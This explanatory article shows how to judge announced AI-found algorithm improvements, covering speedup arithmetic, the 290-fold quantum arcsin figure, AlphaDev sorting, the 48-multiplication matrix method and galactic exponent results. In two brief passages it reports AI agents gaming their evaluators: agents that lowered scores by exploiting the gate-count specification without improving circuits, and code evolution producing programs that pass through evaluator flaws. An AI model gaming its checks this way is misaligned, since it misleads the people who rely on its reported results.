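# Judging the practical significance of AI-discovered algorithmic improvements

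## The kinds of speedup claim and the questions to ask of them

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to solve a problem. Most problems can be solved by many algorithms, some far faster than others. For decades mathematicians and programmers looked for the faster ones by hand, with some help from conventional search software. Since about 2023, AI systems based on large language models (programs trained on text and code that can write both) have done part of this work. Their makers announce the results as percentages, multiples or lower exponents. A 23% gain in one announcement and a 290-fold gain in another may measure different things, and a reader can't work out from either figure alone how much time, money or electricity the algorithm saves.

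### How AI systems find algorithms

Most of the gains now running in real software come from *code evolution*, a loop in which a language model rewrites a program, an automatic test scores the new version, and the model receives some of the best-scoring versions as material for its next attempt. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies a working program, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes the *evaluator*, a test that runs each candidate program and scores it for correctness and speed, or for whatever else the person wants. The software then runs the loop by itself. It shows the model an earlier program, along with other past attempts and their scores, and asks for an edit. It applies the edit, runs the evaluator, and stores the result in a database. Candidates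 face easy tests first, so only the promising ones reach the demanding tests, which can take on the order of 100 hours of computing for a single candidate.

The evaluator replaces human judgment, so the results depend heavily on how well it is written. When Novikov and colleagues searched for ways to multiply small matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications, they rounded every entry of a proposed solution to a whole or half number before checking it, so that a nearly right answer could not pass as an exact one. The loop improves whatever the evaluator measures. If the evaluator measures speed on one chip at five input sizes, the user can expect a speedup on that chip at those sizes, but it may not carry over to other chips or sizes.

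Using language models to evolve programs has quickly become cheap. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve handles files of hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. FunSearch was also unreliable. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 independent runs reached its best-known mathematical result. By September 2026, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) had reported ten new records in a geometry problem for $28, using a single Python script that calls a model once per round. Many people can now afford to run such a search repeatedly, so a published gain may be the best of many runs.

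The loop needs something to run and score, and some algorithms can't be tested this way. An algorithm may be faster only on inputs too large for any computer, or it may need a quantum computer bigger than any yet built. In 2026 general-purpose models began to supply algorithms of this sort together with proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, present faster algorithms for two classic problems. Claude, Anthropic's model, found the core method in a session with no human input, after an Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the method, and Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Sparse Matrix Multiplication Exponent 1.5 in the Low-bandwidth Model* (2026) likewise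 used OpenAI's models for help with the algorithm and its proof, and used AI to write the results in Lean.

*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a system that combines the two approaches. Teams of language-model agents write quantum programs in Lean and prove both that each program is correct and how many steps it takes. The proof replaces the evaluator because ordinary computers can test quantum algorithms only on small or restricted cases. However, the proof establishes only a step count, and nobody has timed the program.

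### Five kinds of claim

Announcements of AI-found improvements make claims of five kinds.

1. A lower exponent. The exponent is the power of the input size at which an algorithm's cost grows for very large inputs. Example: Alman and Vassilevska Williams brought it down from 2 to 1.9992 for the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero.
2. A lower operation count, meaning fewer arithmetic steps or instructions, whatever time they take. Example: AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method of its type needed 49.
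3. A faster component. One part of a larger program takes less time. In AI work the part is often a *kernel*, a small program that does one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a GPU or similar chip. Example: in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, a kernel used in training the company's Gemini models became 23% faster.
4. A cheaper whole system. The complete job takes less time or money. Example: that same kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
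5. A better trained model for the same computation. Here the new code changes how a model learns or how its parts fit together, and the gain appears as quality. Example: in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, changes to a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.

The words "for the same computation" are important in the fifth kind because a model can also improve through longer training or a larger size, both of which take more computation. Google DeepMind's update gives no computing budget for the DNA model before or after the change, so the 30% improvement shows that the model got better but not whether that took more computation.

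Each kind of speedup claim needs its own evidence. Someone has to write and time the program to show that a lower operation count makes a component faster. Showing that the faster component makes the whole system faster also requires knowing what share of the system's running time the component took before the change. Many announcements stop at one of the earlier claims, which is not a fault in itself.

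Some claims fit two kinds at once. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and also improved the model's quality. Whether a speedup applies to a component or a whole system can also depend on who is using it. Schrödinger, a company that makes chemistry software, reported a roughly fourfold speedup in training and running its machine-learned force fields, which are models of how atoms push and pull on each other. Training the force field is the whole job for the engineer who does it, but only one of several steps for a drug company screening molecules. The same questions apply to savings in resources other than time. For example, AlphaEvolve's changes to Spanner, a Google database, cut the amount of data written to storage for each request by 20%.

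### Speedup and time saved

*Speedup* means the old running time divided by the new one. The old time belongs to the *baseline*, the existing program or method with which someone compares the new one. If the baseline takes time *T*₀ and the new program takes *T*₁, then

speedup *s* = *T*₀ / *T*₁, and fraction of time saved = 1 − 1/*s*.

Everyday phrases make these two numbers easy to confuse. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes. If a new program is "70% faster" in the sense that it does 1.7 times as much work per minute, the speedup is 1.7 and the job takes about 59 minutes, a saving of 41%. If the new program takes "70% less time", the job takes 30 minutes and the speedup is 3.3, nearly twice as large. Announcements do not always make clear which meaning is intended.

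| Speedup | Time saved | A 100-minute job now takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% | 99 minutes |
| 1.23 | 19% | 81 minutes |
| 1.7 | 41% | 59 minutes |
| 2 | 50% | 50 minutes |
| 3.3 | 70% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 290 | 99.7% | 21 seconds |

A percentage speedup can mean an increase in speed or a reduction in running time. For gains of a percent or two, confusing them is harmless because the two figures are nearly equal. The difference is larger at 23%. A speedup of 1.23 reduces running time by 19%, while a 23% reduction in running time is a speedup of 1.30. A program that is 100% faster takes half as long, but a 100% reduction in running time is impossible.

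At the other end of the table, the savings level off. Raising the speedup from 10 to 290 saves less than ten more minutes on the 100-minute job. That difference is small for someone with a fixed amount of work, who cares about time saved. But someone who wants to do as much work as possible on the same machines cares about the speedup itself, and a speedup of 290 allows 29 times as many runs as a speedup of 10.

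Successive speedups multiply. A speedup of 1.7 followed by one of 2 gives a total speedup of 3.4, which saves 71% of the original time. Adding the separate savings of 41% and 50% would wrongly give 91%.

All of this applies to what was timed, which is often only one component. The *end-to-end saving* is the reduction in the time or cost of the whole job. Suppose a kernel accounts for 5 of the job's 100 minutes. Doubling its speed saves 2.5 minutes, or 2.5% of the total, and even cutting its running time to zero would save only 5%.

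### Why the size of the figure is a poor guide

A speedup claim can be proved and still have no effect on the software people run. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that reaches the record exponent for matrix multiplication, which OpenAI first proved, and calls the algorithm "galactic". A *galactic algorithm* is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur. Such a result can matter a great deal to theory, but someone deciding whether to replace a matrix library can ignore it. Other speedups can have little practical effect for more ordinary reasons, for instance because the improved component took up only a small part of the total running time or because few people run the program.

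The significance of a percentage improvement also depends on the total it applies to. Google DeepMind reports that the logistics firm FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4% and saves over 15,000 kilometers of driving a year. These figures suggest that the routes totaled about 150,000 kilometers a year, on the order of what one long-haul truck can cover. Google DeepMind also says that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. That percentage is about fifteen times smaller, but it applies to one of the largest fleets of computers. Novikov and colleagues considered scale when choosing their engineering targets, and picked components that run repeatedly over a long time.

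A gain's yearly value is roughly the end-to-end saving times the whole job's yearly cost, minus the cost of finding, checking and maintaining the new program. A 1% saving on a job that costs $100 million a year saves $1 million a year. A 90% saving on a job that costs $1,000 a year saves $900, which might not pay for the afternoon an engineer spends reviewing the code. This estimate leaves out the value of getting results sooner, which sometimes matters most. Gabriel Marques, who leads machine learning at Schrödinger, said that faster force fields let companies screen molecules "in days rather than months", and a research team may care about that far more than about the computing bill.

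### The questions, in order

To put numbers into that estimate, an assessor has to ask several questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. The first questions are what kind of claim the makers are announcing, which number they chose to report, and what they left out. If the number is an exponent or an operation count, the next question is whether it leads to any saving in running time at sizes that people use. The assessor also has to check that the faster program is still correct before timing it, since a program can return wrong answers very quickly, and code evolution sometimes produces programs that score well through a flaw in the evaluator.

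The next questions are about measurement. How did the developers time the two programs, and would repeating the test give similar results? Was the baseline the best program available, or just an easy one to beat? Is the new program also faster on other chips and other inputs? What share of the whole job's running time does the improved part account for? An assessor with decent answers to these questions can estimate the end-to-end saving.

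Much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own private systems, so it also matters who else can confirm the figure. One useful sign is that the maintainers of real software accepted the change and still use it a year later. The remaining questions are about what the AI added. How much of the credit belongs to the AI, rather than to the people who wrote the evaluator and the researchers whose ideas it reused? Would a good engineer, or a conventional automatic search over the program's settings, have found the same gain for the same money? And how does the gain compare with the yearly improvement in the field's algorithms before the AI was used?

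## Reading an announcement: which number is reported and what it leaves out

On November 23, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had improved several quantum algorithms. Within two days, news sites were reporting gains of "up to 290 times". That number was calculated by comparing the estimated computing resources needed for two versions of one small routine, and nobody has run either version on a quantum computer.

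### What the 290 counts

The figure comes from *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, a paper by Shirobokov, Jaderberg and 23 other researchers working at Google. It is for a routine that computes arcsin, the inverse of the sine function, for numbers with 25 binary digits. Many quantum algorithms use arcsin to load numbers into a quantum state. The paper measures the resources a routine needs by multiplying the number of qubits (the units of quantum memory) by the number of T gates, a type of operation that is resource-intensive on quantum computers that correct their own errors.

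| | Earlier circuit (2018) | New circuit | Old divided by new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 245 | 100 | 2.45 |
| T gates | 440,576 | 3,698 | 119 |
| Qubits × T gates | about 108 million | 369,800 | 292 |

The researchers assume a machine that performs T gates at a fixed rate, so running time depends on the number of T gates and memory on the number of qubits. On that assumption, the speedup would be a factor of about 119, and the remaining factor of 2.45 is a saving in memory. The product of the two is not a speedup, though it is a reasonable way to compare circuits because designers can often trade qubits for gates.

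The baseline is also an estimate, which the researchers calculated from the earlier circuit's 2018 description. They left out some of its smaller parts and allowed it larger errors than the new circuit. These choices favor the old circuit, so the paper gives the gain as *more than* 290. However, a footnote mentions a recent method for one step, the inverse square root, that could reduce the resources the 2018 design needs by up to a factor of three, which would bring the gain closer to 100. Formal proof, the main subject of the announcement, was essential to only a small part of the gain. Circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds already needed 260 times fewer resources than the baseline, and the circuits that needed a proof reduced this by a further 11%.

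The agents also reduced the resources needed for three scientific simulations, by factors of 11.8, 8.2 and 2.5. These simulations are much closer to complete applications than the arcsin routine, which is far smaller but useful only as part of a larger algorithm. They are also far too large for the first error-corrected machines, which researchers expect to run about a million operations. A single run of the fusion simulation would need 4,338 error-corrected qubits and roughly 100 billion T gates, and the full calculation takes 500 runs.

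### How the wording changed

In the paper, the researchers describe a reduction in "resource costs" for arcsin. The company's post by Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, has "faster" in its title. In that post, the company called the result "a 290x speedup for arcsin", according to the English extracts in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), a Japanese news item. The company therefore presented an estimated reduction in resources as a gain in speed. It also explained in the post that its resource figure for the fusion simulation combined qubits and operations, which would have helped a careful reader interpret the figure.

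The press then widened the claim from one routine to quantum computing in general. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* ran under the headline "Google AI agents make quantum operations up to 290 times more efficient". Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*, still referred to cost but applied the figure to algorithms in the plural. The headline of a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), was about computing efficiency, but its summary noted that Google claimed only lower resource requirements. The articles were often more accurate than their headlines. In its text, Radar Digital linked the figure to arcsin and warned that the simulations were beyond early hardware.

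With AlphaEvolve, the claimed scope changed from one source to the next. The title of Novikov and colleagues' technical paper called it an agent for "scientific and algorithmic discovery". The post announcing the work was more modest, with a title about "designing advanced algorithms" and a description that mentioned mathematics and practical computing. *Nature* then ran a news story with the headline "DeepMind unveils 'spectacular' general-purpose science AI". In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Ernest Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, thought that "scientific" in the paper's title should have been "mathematical", and that "general-purpose" was the exact opposite of the truth. Simon Frieder, a researcher quoted in the *Nature* story, expected people to use the system only on the "narrow slice" of tasks that they can pose as problems to solve through code.

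### "Up to" and the typical case

An "up to" figure gives only the best result, though the others are sometimes nearly as good. Google's paper on quantum programs also assesses a list-searching method in 121 settings, which vary in how many items the searcher wants and how many entries the machine can check at once. For finding any one of the wanted items, the paper reports gains of up to 1.22. In the underlying figures, the gain is between about 1.15 and 1.22 in 100 of the settings and there is none in the other 21, so the maximum is a fair description of most cases. For finding all the wanted items, the paper reports gains of up to 2.57, but they range from nothing to that maximum, so a reader who knows only the maximum can't tell what gain to expect in a given setting.

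The 290 is a much worse guide to the paper's other results. With the best setting used for the search problem, the gains on the five problems are 2.5, 2.6, 8.2, 11.8 and 290, with a median of 8.2. The "up to" in the headlines is also odd, because it turns the paper's lower limit for one routine into an upper limit for a whole field.

A month earlier, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had reported similar work with Anthropic's model Claude in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*. Their summary gives the number of successes on eight tasks. In seven, the new circuits needed both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates (another resource-intensive operation) than the best known designs. In the eighth, the search found a new design with a better trade-off between the two. Anthropic's own post, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), opens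 with improvements "in some cases by an order of magnitude or more". Both descriptions are useful, but another team can better judge its chances on a new task from the count of successes, because the order-of-magnitude figure shows only what a very good result looks like.

### Successes without the attempts behind them

The seven-of-eight figure is informative because Gu and colleagues report all eight. Davis's main complaint about AlphaEvolve was that outsiders could not make this kind of count. Google DeepMind had tried the system on "over 50" mathematical problems. By Davis's account, it at least matched the best known solution on 75% of them and beat it on 20%, or 13 problems. But the company had published the statements of only those 13, saying that "to avoid clutter" it left out the problems where AlphaEvolve only matched earlier work. The total number of problems is also uncertain,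 since 13 is 20% of 65 but 26% of 50.

One of the 13 was the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. In 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Davis asked whether the team had tried only 11 dimensions, where the gap between the record and the proven upper limit (868) is especially large, or had tried others and failed. He also asked how many hours people had worked, how many attempts they had made with different settings, and how much computing they had used, for failures as well as successes.

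Missing attempts matter more for some types of result than for others. An arrangement of 593 spheres is valid whether it took one attempt or ten thousand. The number of failures matters only for estimating what the discovery cost and how likely the system is to succeed on the next problem. At FunSearch's success rate of 4 runs in 140, a user with a budget for five runs would probably have had no successes.

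Unreported attempts can exaggerate a measured speedup. Suppose an engineer times 20 new programs that are all exactly as fast as the old one, and random variation typically shifts each measurement by 2%. On average, the best of the 20 will appear almost 4% faster. An announcement that reports only that program's first measurement would describe a gain that doesn't exist. Timing the winner again removes this error, so it helps to know whether the published figure comes from the search or from a later test.

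Google DeepMind disclosed more about its quantum work in 2026. The paper on quantum programs reports the settings in which the agents only matched earlier methods and describes some of the problems that arose. For example, some agents lowered their score by exploiting how the specification counted gates, without improving the circuit. The researchers revised the specification to close such loopholes. They also released the problem specifications and the verified solutions, so outsiders can check the counts.

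According to a Taiwanese news report, *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), Anthropic said that one task, an operation on elliptic curves, ran for about 53 hours. It also said that people wrote the initial instructions and occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely. These details answer, for Claude, part of what Davis asked about AlphaEvolve, but the computing bill also depends on how much the model did in each hour.

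### When specialists and publicity disagree

Davis found AlphaEvolve's practical results at Google impressive, including the recovered computing capacity, the shorter Gemini training, and speedups of 32% and 15% in other computations. He added that he had too little information and expertise in those areas to judge the results reliably. He also called the drop from FunSearch's millions of samples to AlphaEvolve's thousands "a remarkable and unexpected improvement", though it appeared only as a row in a comparison table. Much of the publicity had focused on the method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which Davis doubted had much practical value.

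*The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, an essay by an academic who works on evolutionary algorithms, argues that the announcement covered the problems solved in more detail than what was new in the method. The essay accepts that the results are real and the problems important, but points out that researchers in this field have been beating human solutions for many years and have an annual prize for it. It also credits the combination of a language model and an evolutionary search with going, within limits, beyond what people had already found.

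Specialists can also be more impressed by a result than the public is, while rejecting what the public thinks it means. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, produced with an internal Claude model. The proof rules out a certain kind of large quantum speedup for yes-or-no questions about random data. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist with 137,000 followers on X, wrote that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", meaning the hope that quantum computers will far outperform ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that most specialists had never believed in that kind of speedup, and that the proof doesn't affect quantum methods for factoring numbers or simulating chemistry. Yet Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009,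 described himself as "awestruck". Some researchers had built their whole research programs around trying to prove the conjecture.

So an expert's reaction is most useful when we know which part of the claim the expert is judging. Aaronson's awe is good evidence that the proof was a major achievement, but it is not evidence about computing costs. Likewise, Davis's doubts about the 4×4 method don't count against the savings in Google's data centers.

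### What a complete announcement contains

An announcement, or the paper behind it, should give these facts:

1. What the number counts (time, operations, memory, money or quality), and whether someone measured it or calculated it.
2. The old and new values as well as the ratio. The qubit and gate counts for arcsin, for example, show at once that 290 is not a speedup.
3. The exact baseline, with its version or date.
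4. The machine and the input sizes, or a plain statement that no existing machine can run the program.
5. The typical and worst results next to the best one.
6. How many problems and runs the team tried, including the failures.
7. The human hours and the computing cost of the search.
8. The improved part's share of the whole job's cost before the change.

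## Operation counts and exponents compared with running time

A program's running time depends on how many operations it performs, how long each one takes, and how many the chip can do at once. An algorithm with a lower operation count can therefore run more slowly than the one it replaces, even in a program that sorts three numbers.

### Seventeen instructions against eighteen

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) presented AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that learned by trial and error to write sorting routines in machine instructions. Its routine for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the human-written benchmark. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) then presented a plain C++ routine for the same job, which recent compilers turn into 18 instructions. Neri timed both routines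 on 32,768 randomly drawn cases and subtracted the time spent reading the list of cases. Neri's routine was 1.06 times as fast as AlphaDev's with one compiler and 1.24 times as fast with another, though it was one instruction longer. Further tests on two processors gave speedups between 1.07 and 1.29.

A modern chip can start several instructions at once if none of them uses another's result. Running time therefore often depends more on the longest chain of instructions that must run one after another than on the total number of instructions. Some instructions, especially those that fetch data from memory, are also much slower than others.

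It is unclear even what to count. Mankowitz and colleagues reported a brute-force proof that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers, but Neri responded with programs of 14 and 15 instructions. The 14-instruction program contains a loop, so the chip may execute some instructions more than once. The 15-instruction program has no loop, but it looks up each number's final position in a small table.

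The AlphaDev team knew that program length was an imperfect proxy for running time, and measured the correlation between the two. For routines that sort a fixed number of items, from three to seven, it was between 0.98 and 1.00. Routines that accept lists of varying length contain branches, where the data determines which instructions the chip runs next. For these routines, the correlation was 0.65 for up to three items, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, so longer programs tended to be faster in the last group. On a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev beat a 13-instruction human solution with a 29-instruction program that replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. Mankowitz and colleagues concluded that in such cases the search should optimize measured time directly.

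Neri's result shows that even a correlation of 1.00 has limits. The correlation describes only the programs that one search produced, and Neri's routine did not come from that search.

### Forty-eight multiplications against forty-nine

The most publicized operation count of recent years is AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions, and a later version needs only 15. Saving one multiplication isn't worth the extra additions for a single pair of 2×2 matrices, but the method also works when each entry is itself a matrix. A program can cut two large matrices into four blocks each, do seven block multiplications instead of eight, and do each of those multiplications the same way. Multiplying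 two large blocks takes far longer than adding them, so on a large enough matrix, skipping one multiplication saves more time than the extra additions take.

Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 grids of blocks with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method uses 48, which saves about 2% each time the program divides a matrix into such a grid. If the program keeps dividing the blocks until they are single numbers, each fourfold increase in the side of the matrix requires 48 times as many multiplications, instead of 49. The exponent is therefore log 48 / log 4 ≈ 2.792, compared with log 49 / log 4 ≈ 2.807 for Strassen's method.

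Another drawback of the original version was that it used complex numbers even when the matrices held only real ones. As Davis pointed out, one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so on real matrices the 48 multiplications become at least 50 real ones, or 144 if all 48 are complex. This objection applied for less than a month, until Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transformed AlphaEvolve's solution into one that uses only fractions. Their version works in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0, and for these AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had already found a method with 47 multiplications.

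The extra additions are a more lasting problem. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a complete program for a 48-multiplication method and reports a total of (387/32) × *n*^2.792 operations for large *n*. That total implies 355 additions and scalings for each 4×4 grid.

| Method for a 4×4 grid | Multiplications | Additions and scalings |
|---|---|---|
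| Schoolbook | 64 | 48 |
| Strassen twice, in the 15-addition version | 49 | 165 |
| 48-multiplication method with fractions | 48 | 355 |

The newer method saves one multiplication and adds 190 other operations. If the blocks have side *m* and the program multiplies them in the schoolbook way, one block multiplication takes about 2*m*³ operations and one block addition takes *m*². The two methods then break even at *m* = 95, which is a full matrix of side 380. Above that size, the saving rises towards a limit of 2%.

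This estimate wrongly treats all operations as equally fast. When a chip adds two large blocks, it fetches two numbers from memory and stores a third for every addition, so it spends most of the time waiting for data. When it multiplies blocks, it can use each fetched number many times. If an operation in a block addition takes ten times as long as one in a block multiplication, the break-even point rises from side 380 to side 3,800. On AI chips, which do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch data, this ratio can be in the hundreds.

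Chip designers have also built their hardware around the schoolbook method. Most processors can do a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, so the schoolbook 4×4 product takes 64 instructions, compared with roughly 400 operations for the new method. AI chips also have circuits that multiply whole small blocks in the schoolbook way, so a method that saves multiplications can help only above the level of those blocks.

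A faster method can also be less accurate. Computers round most results, and methods like Strassen's add and subtract entries before multiplying them, which can make the rounding errors grow. In the thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* on a Julia programming language forum, a user objected that AlphaEvolve's search didn't measure this error. The 2026 paper partly addresses this concern with a variant that is more accurate in practice than earlier fast methods of its kind. An engineer would still have to check that it is accurate enough for the job.

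### Was 48 a record?

Much older methods need 48 multiplications or fewer, as people pointed out soon after the announcement, but those methods solve an easier problem.

In 1968 Shmuel Winograd found a way to compute sums such as *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ with fewer multiplications when multiplying matrices. He replaced the two multiplications with one, (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁), which equals the sum plus *x*₁*x*₂ + *y*₁*y*₂. The *x* values come from a row of the first matrix and the *y* values from a column of the second, so a program can compute *x*₁*x*₂ once per row and *y*₁*y*₂ once per column, then subtract them where needed. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 multiplications for the 16 entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, or 48 in all. According to *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the Maple mathematics software, Waksman reduced the number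 to 46 in 1970 for number systems that allow division by 2, and Rosowski later removed the need for division.

Winograd's trick requires *y*₂*x*₂ to equal *x*₂*y*₂. That holds for ordinary numbers but not for matrices, so a program can't apply the trick to blocks and then to blocks within blocks. The methods of Strassen and AlphaEvolve keep the factors of every product in their original order, so they work at every level. Google DeepMind called Strassen's algorithm the best previously known "in this setting". The claim is true only with that qualification, because 46 multiplications are enough for a single pair of 4×4 matrices of real numbers. The schoolbook method is probably still the better choice for that task, for the hardware reasons above.

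### Crossover size

The *crossover size* is the input size above which a new algorithm becomes faster than the old one. Suppose the old algorithm takes *A* × *n*^*a* steps on an input of size *n* and the new one takes *B* × *n*^*b*, with a smaller exponent *b*. The multipliers *A* and *B* are the *constants*, which theorists usually leave out when they state a result. The new algorithm wins when

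*n* > (*B*/*A*)^(1/(*a* − *b*)).

The crossover size is the ratio of the two methods' constants raised to the power of 1 divided by the gap between their exponents, so when the gap is narrow, even a modest difference in constants makes the crossover size very large. For galactic algorithms, it is larger than any real input. Strassen's method in its 15-addition version takes about 6*n*^2.807 operations, against 2*n*³ for the schoolbook method, so it needs fewer operations from about *n* = 300. The 48-multiplication method has a constant of about 12. With full recursion, it needs fewer operations than Strassen's method only from about *n* = 3 × 10^20, and no computer could store a matrix that large.

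The table applies the formula to several improvements. The column for a doubled constant also shows the size at which the lower exponent would double the speed if the constants were equal.

| Improvement | Gap between exponents | Crossover if the constant is 2 times larger | Crossover if it is 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 3 to 9/4 | 0.75 | 3 | 22 |
| Matrix multiplication, 3 to 2.807 (Strassen) | 0.193 | 37 | 155,000 |
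| 3SUM, 2 to 1.962 | 0.038 | 84 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| Matrix multiplication, 2.807 to 2.792 | 0.015 | 2 × 10^20 | 10^67 |
| 3SUM, 2 to 1.9992 | 0.0008 | 10^376 | 10^1250 |
| Shortest paths, 3 to 2.9995 | 0.0005 | 10^602 | 10^2000 |

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the *n* numbers and then, for each one, searches the list from both ends for two others that bring the sum to zero, which takes on the order of *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, such as the junctions on a road map. A standard method takes each of the *n* points in turn and checks whether a detour through it shortens the route between any pair, which takes on the order of *n*³ steps.

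The October 2026 paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered these exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For 3SUM, the speedup is *n*^0.0008 if we ignore the constants. It reaches a factor of 2 at about *n* = 10^376, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For a trillion numbers, it saves about 2% of the steps. The textbook method would need 10^24 steps for that input, which would take about 30 million years at a billion steps per second, so neither method is practical at that size.

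Researchers had already sped up the textbook method by factors that grow like powers of log *n*. Even a single factor of log *n* is about 40 for a trillion numbers, and *n*^0.0008 doesn't exceed it until *n* has more than 5,000 digits.

These figures apply only to the first result. By October 11, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, someone had lowered the 3SUM exponent to 1.962 and verified the proof in Lean. With equal constants, that would give a speedup of 2 at 84 million numbers, a realistic input size. The exponent alone therefore no longer rules out a practical gain, which now depends on how large the constants are.

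### What is known about the constants

Published estimates of the constants are scarce. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026), which lowered the exponent by less than 0.00002, states that "the exponent alone does not specify a practical crossover size". A crossover size is available for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes a 27-year-old conjecture that every algorithm for the problem needs exponential time. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that the algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. Brute force is also a weak baseline, because the solvers engineers use avoid checking most of the 2^*n* combinations on many real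 problems.

OpenAI proved the exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication. Pass calls the constants "enormous" but gives no number. They come from the structure of Pass's algorithm. Its building block computes *c* + 2 products of polynomials with *c* multiplications, but the inputs to those multiplications are slightly longer. A larger *c* allows a lower exponent. By Pass's formula, the limit is about 2.37 for *c* = 10, just below the previous record, and 2.26 for *c* = 100. But one use of the block saves too little to cover the overhead, so the algorithm applies it in many variables at once, and each additional variable multiplies the number of products by *c* + 2. With *c* = 10 and eight variables, the algorithm handles 430 million products together.

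The exponent of 9/4 would be useful if the constant were small. At *n* = 10,000, the schoolbook method uses 10^12 multiplications, while *n*^(9/4) is 10^9. Ignoring constants, this is a 1,000-fold gain, so a constant 1,000 times larger would cancel it.

No later discovery can raise that gain by much. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that OpenAI's paper also shows that every method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every *n* ≥ 2. (The Lean proof covers the exponent but not the constant 1/2.) At *n* = 10,000 the minimum is 500 million, so any algorithm needs at least 1/2,000 as many as the schoolbook method and about 1/340 as many as Strassen's. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

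Integer multiplication is a more extreme case. The classic bound for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers is *n* log *n* steps. In September 2026 OpenAI lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 minus 1.6 × 10^−55, and by mid-October others had increased the reduction to about 0.0015. With equal constants, this larger reduction would save about half a percent for trillion-digit numbers. Fast multiplication already relies on the Fourier transform, which a program can break down into many simple steps on pairs of values. According to the essay *What AI math is like* (2026), the new algorithm rearranges the transform so that many of these steps happen together in large batches, and does each batch with slightly fewer operations. The method works only when the batches are huge, so it doesn't help with numbers of ordinary length.

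### What exponent results are good for

Lower exponents do have uses. Before October 2026, theorists worked on the assumption that 3SUM and shortest paths were hard, and they linked many other problems to that assumption. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, counts 15 to 20 problems that are equivalent to 3SUM in this sense and a similar number for shortest paths. According to a note from two years earlier, which the post reproduces, the evidence for the assumption was mostly that many people had tried and failed to find something faster. An algorithm designer who met one of these problems therefore had a good reason to stop looking for a better exponent, but that reason no longer holds.

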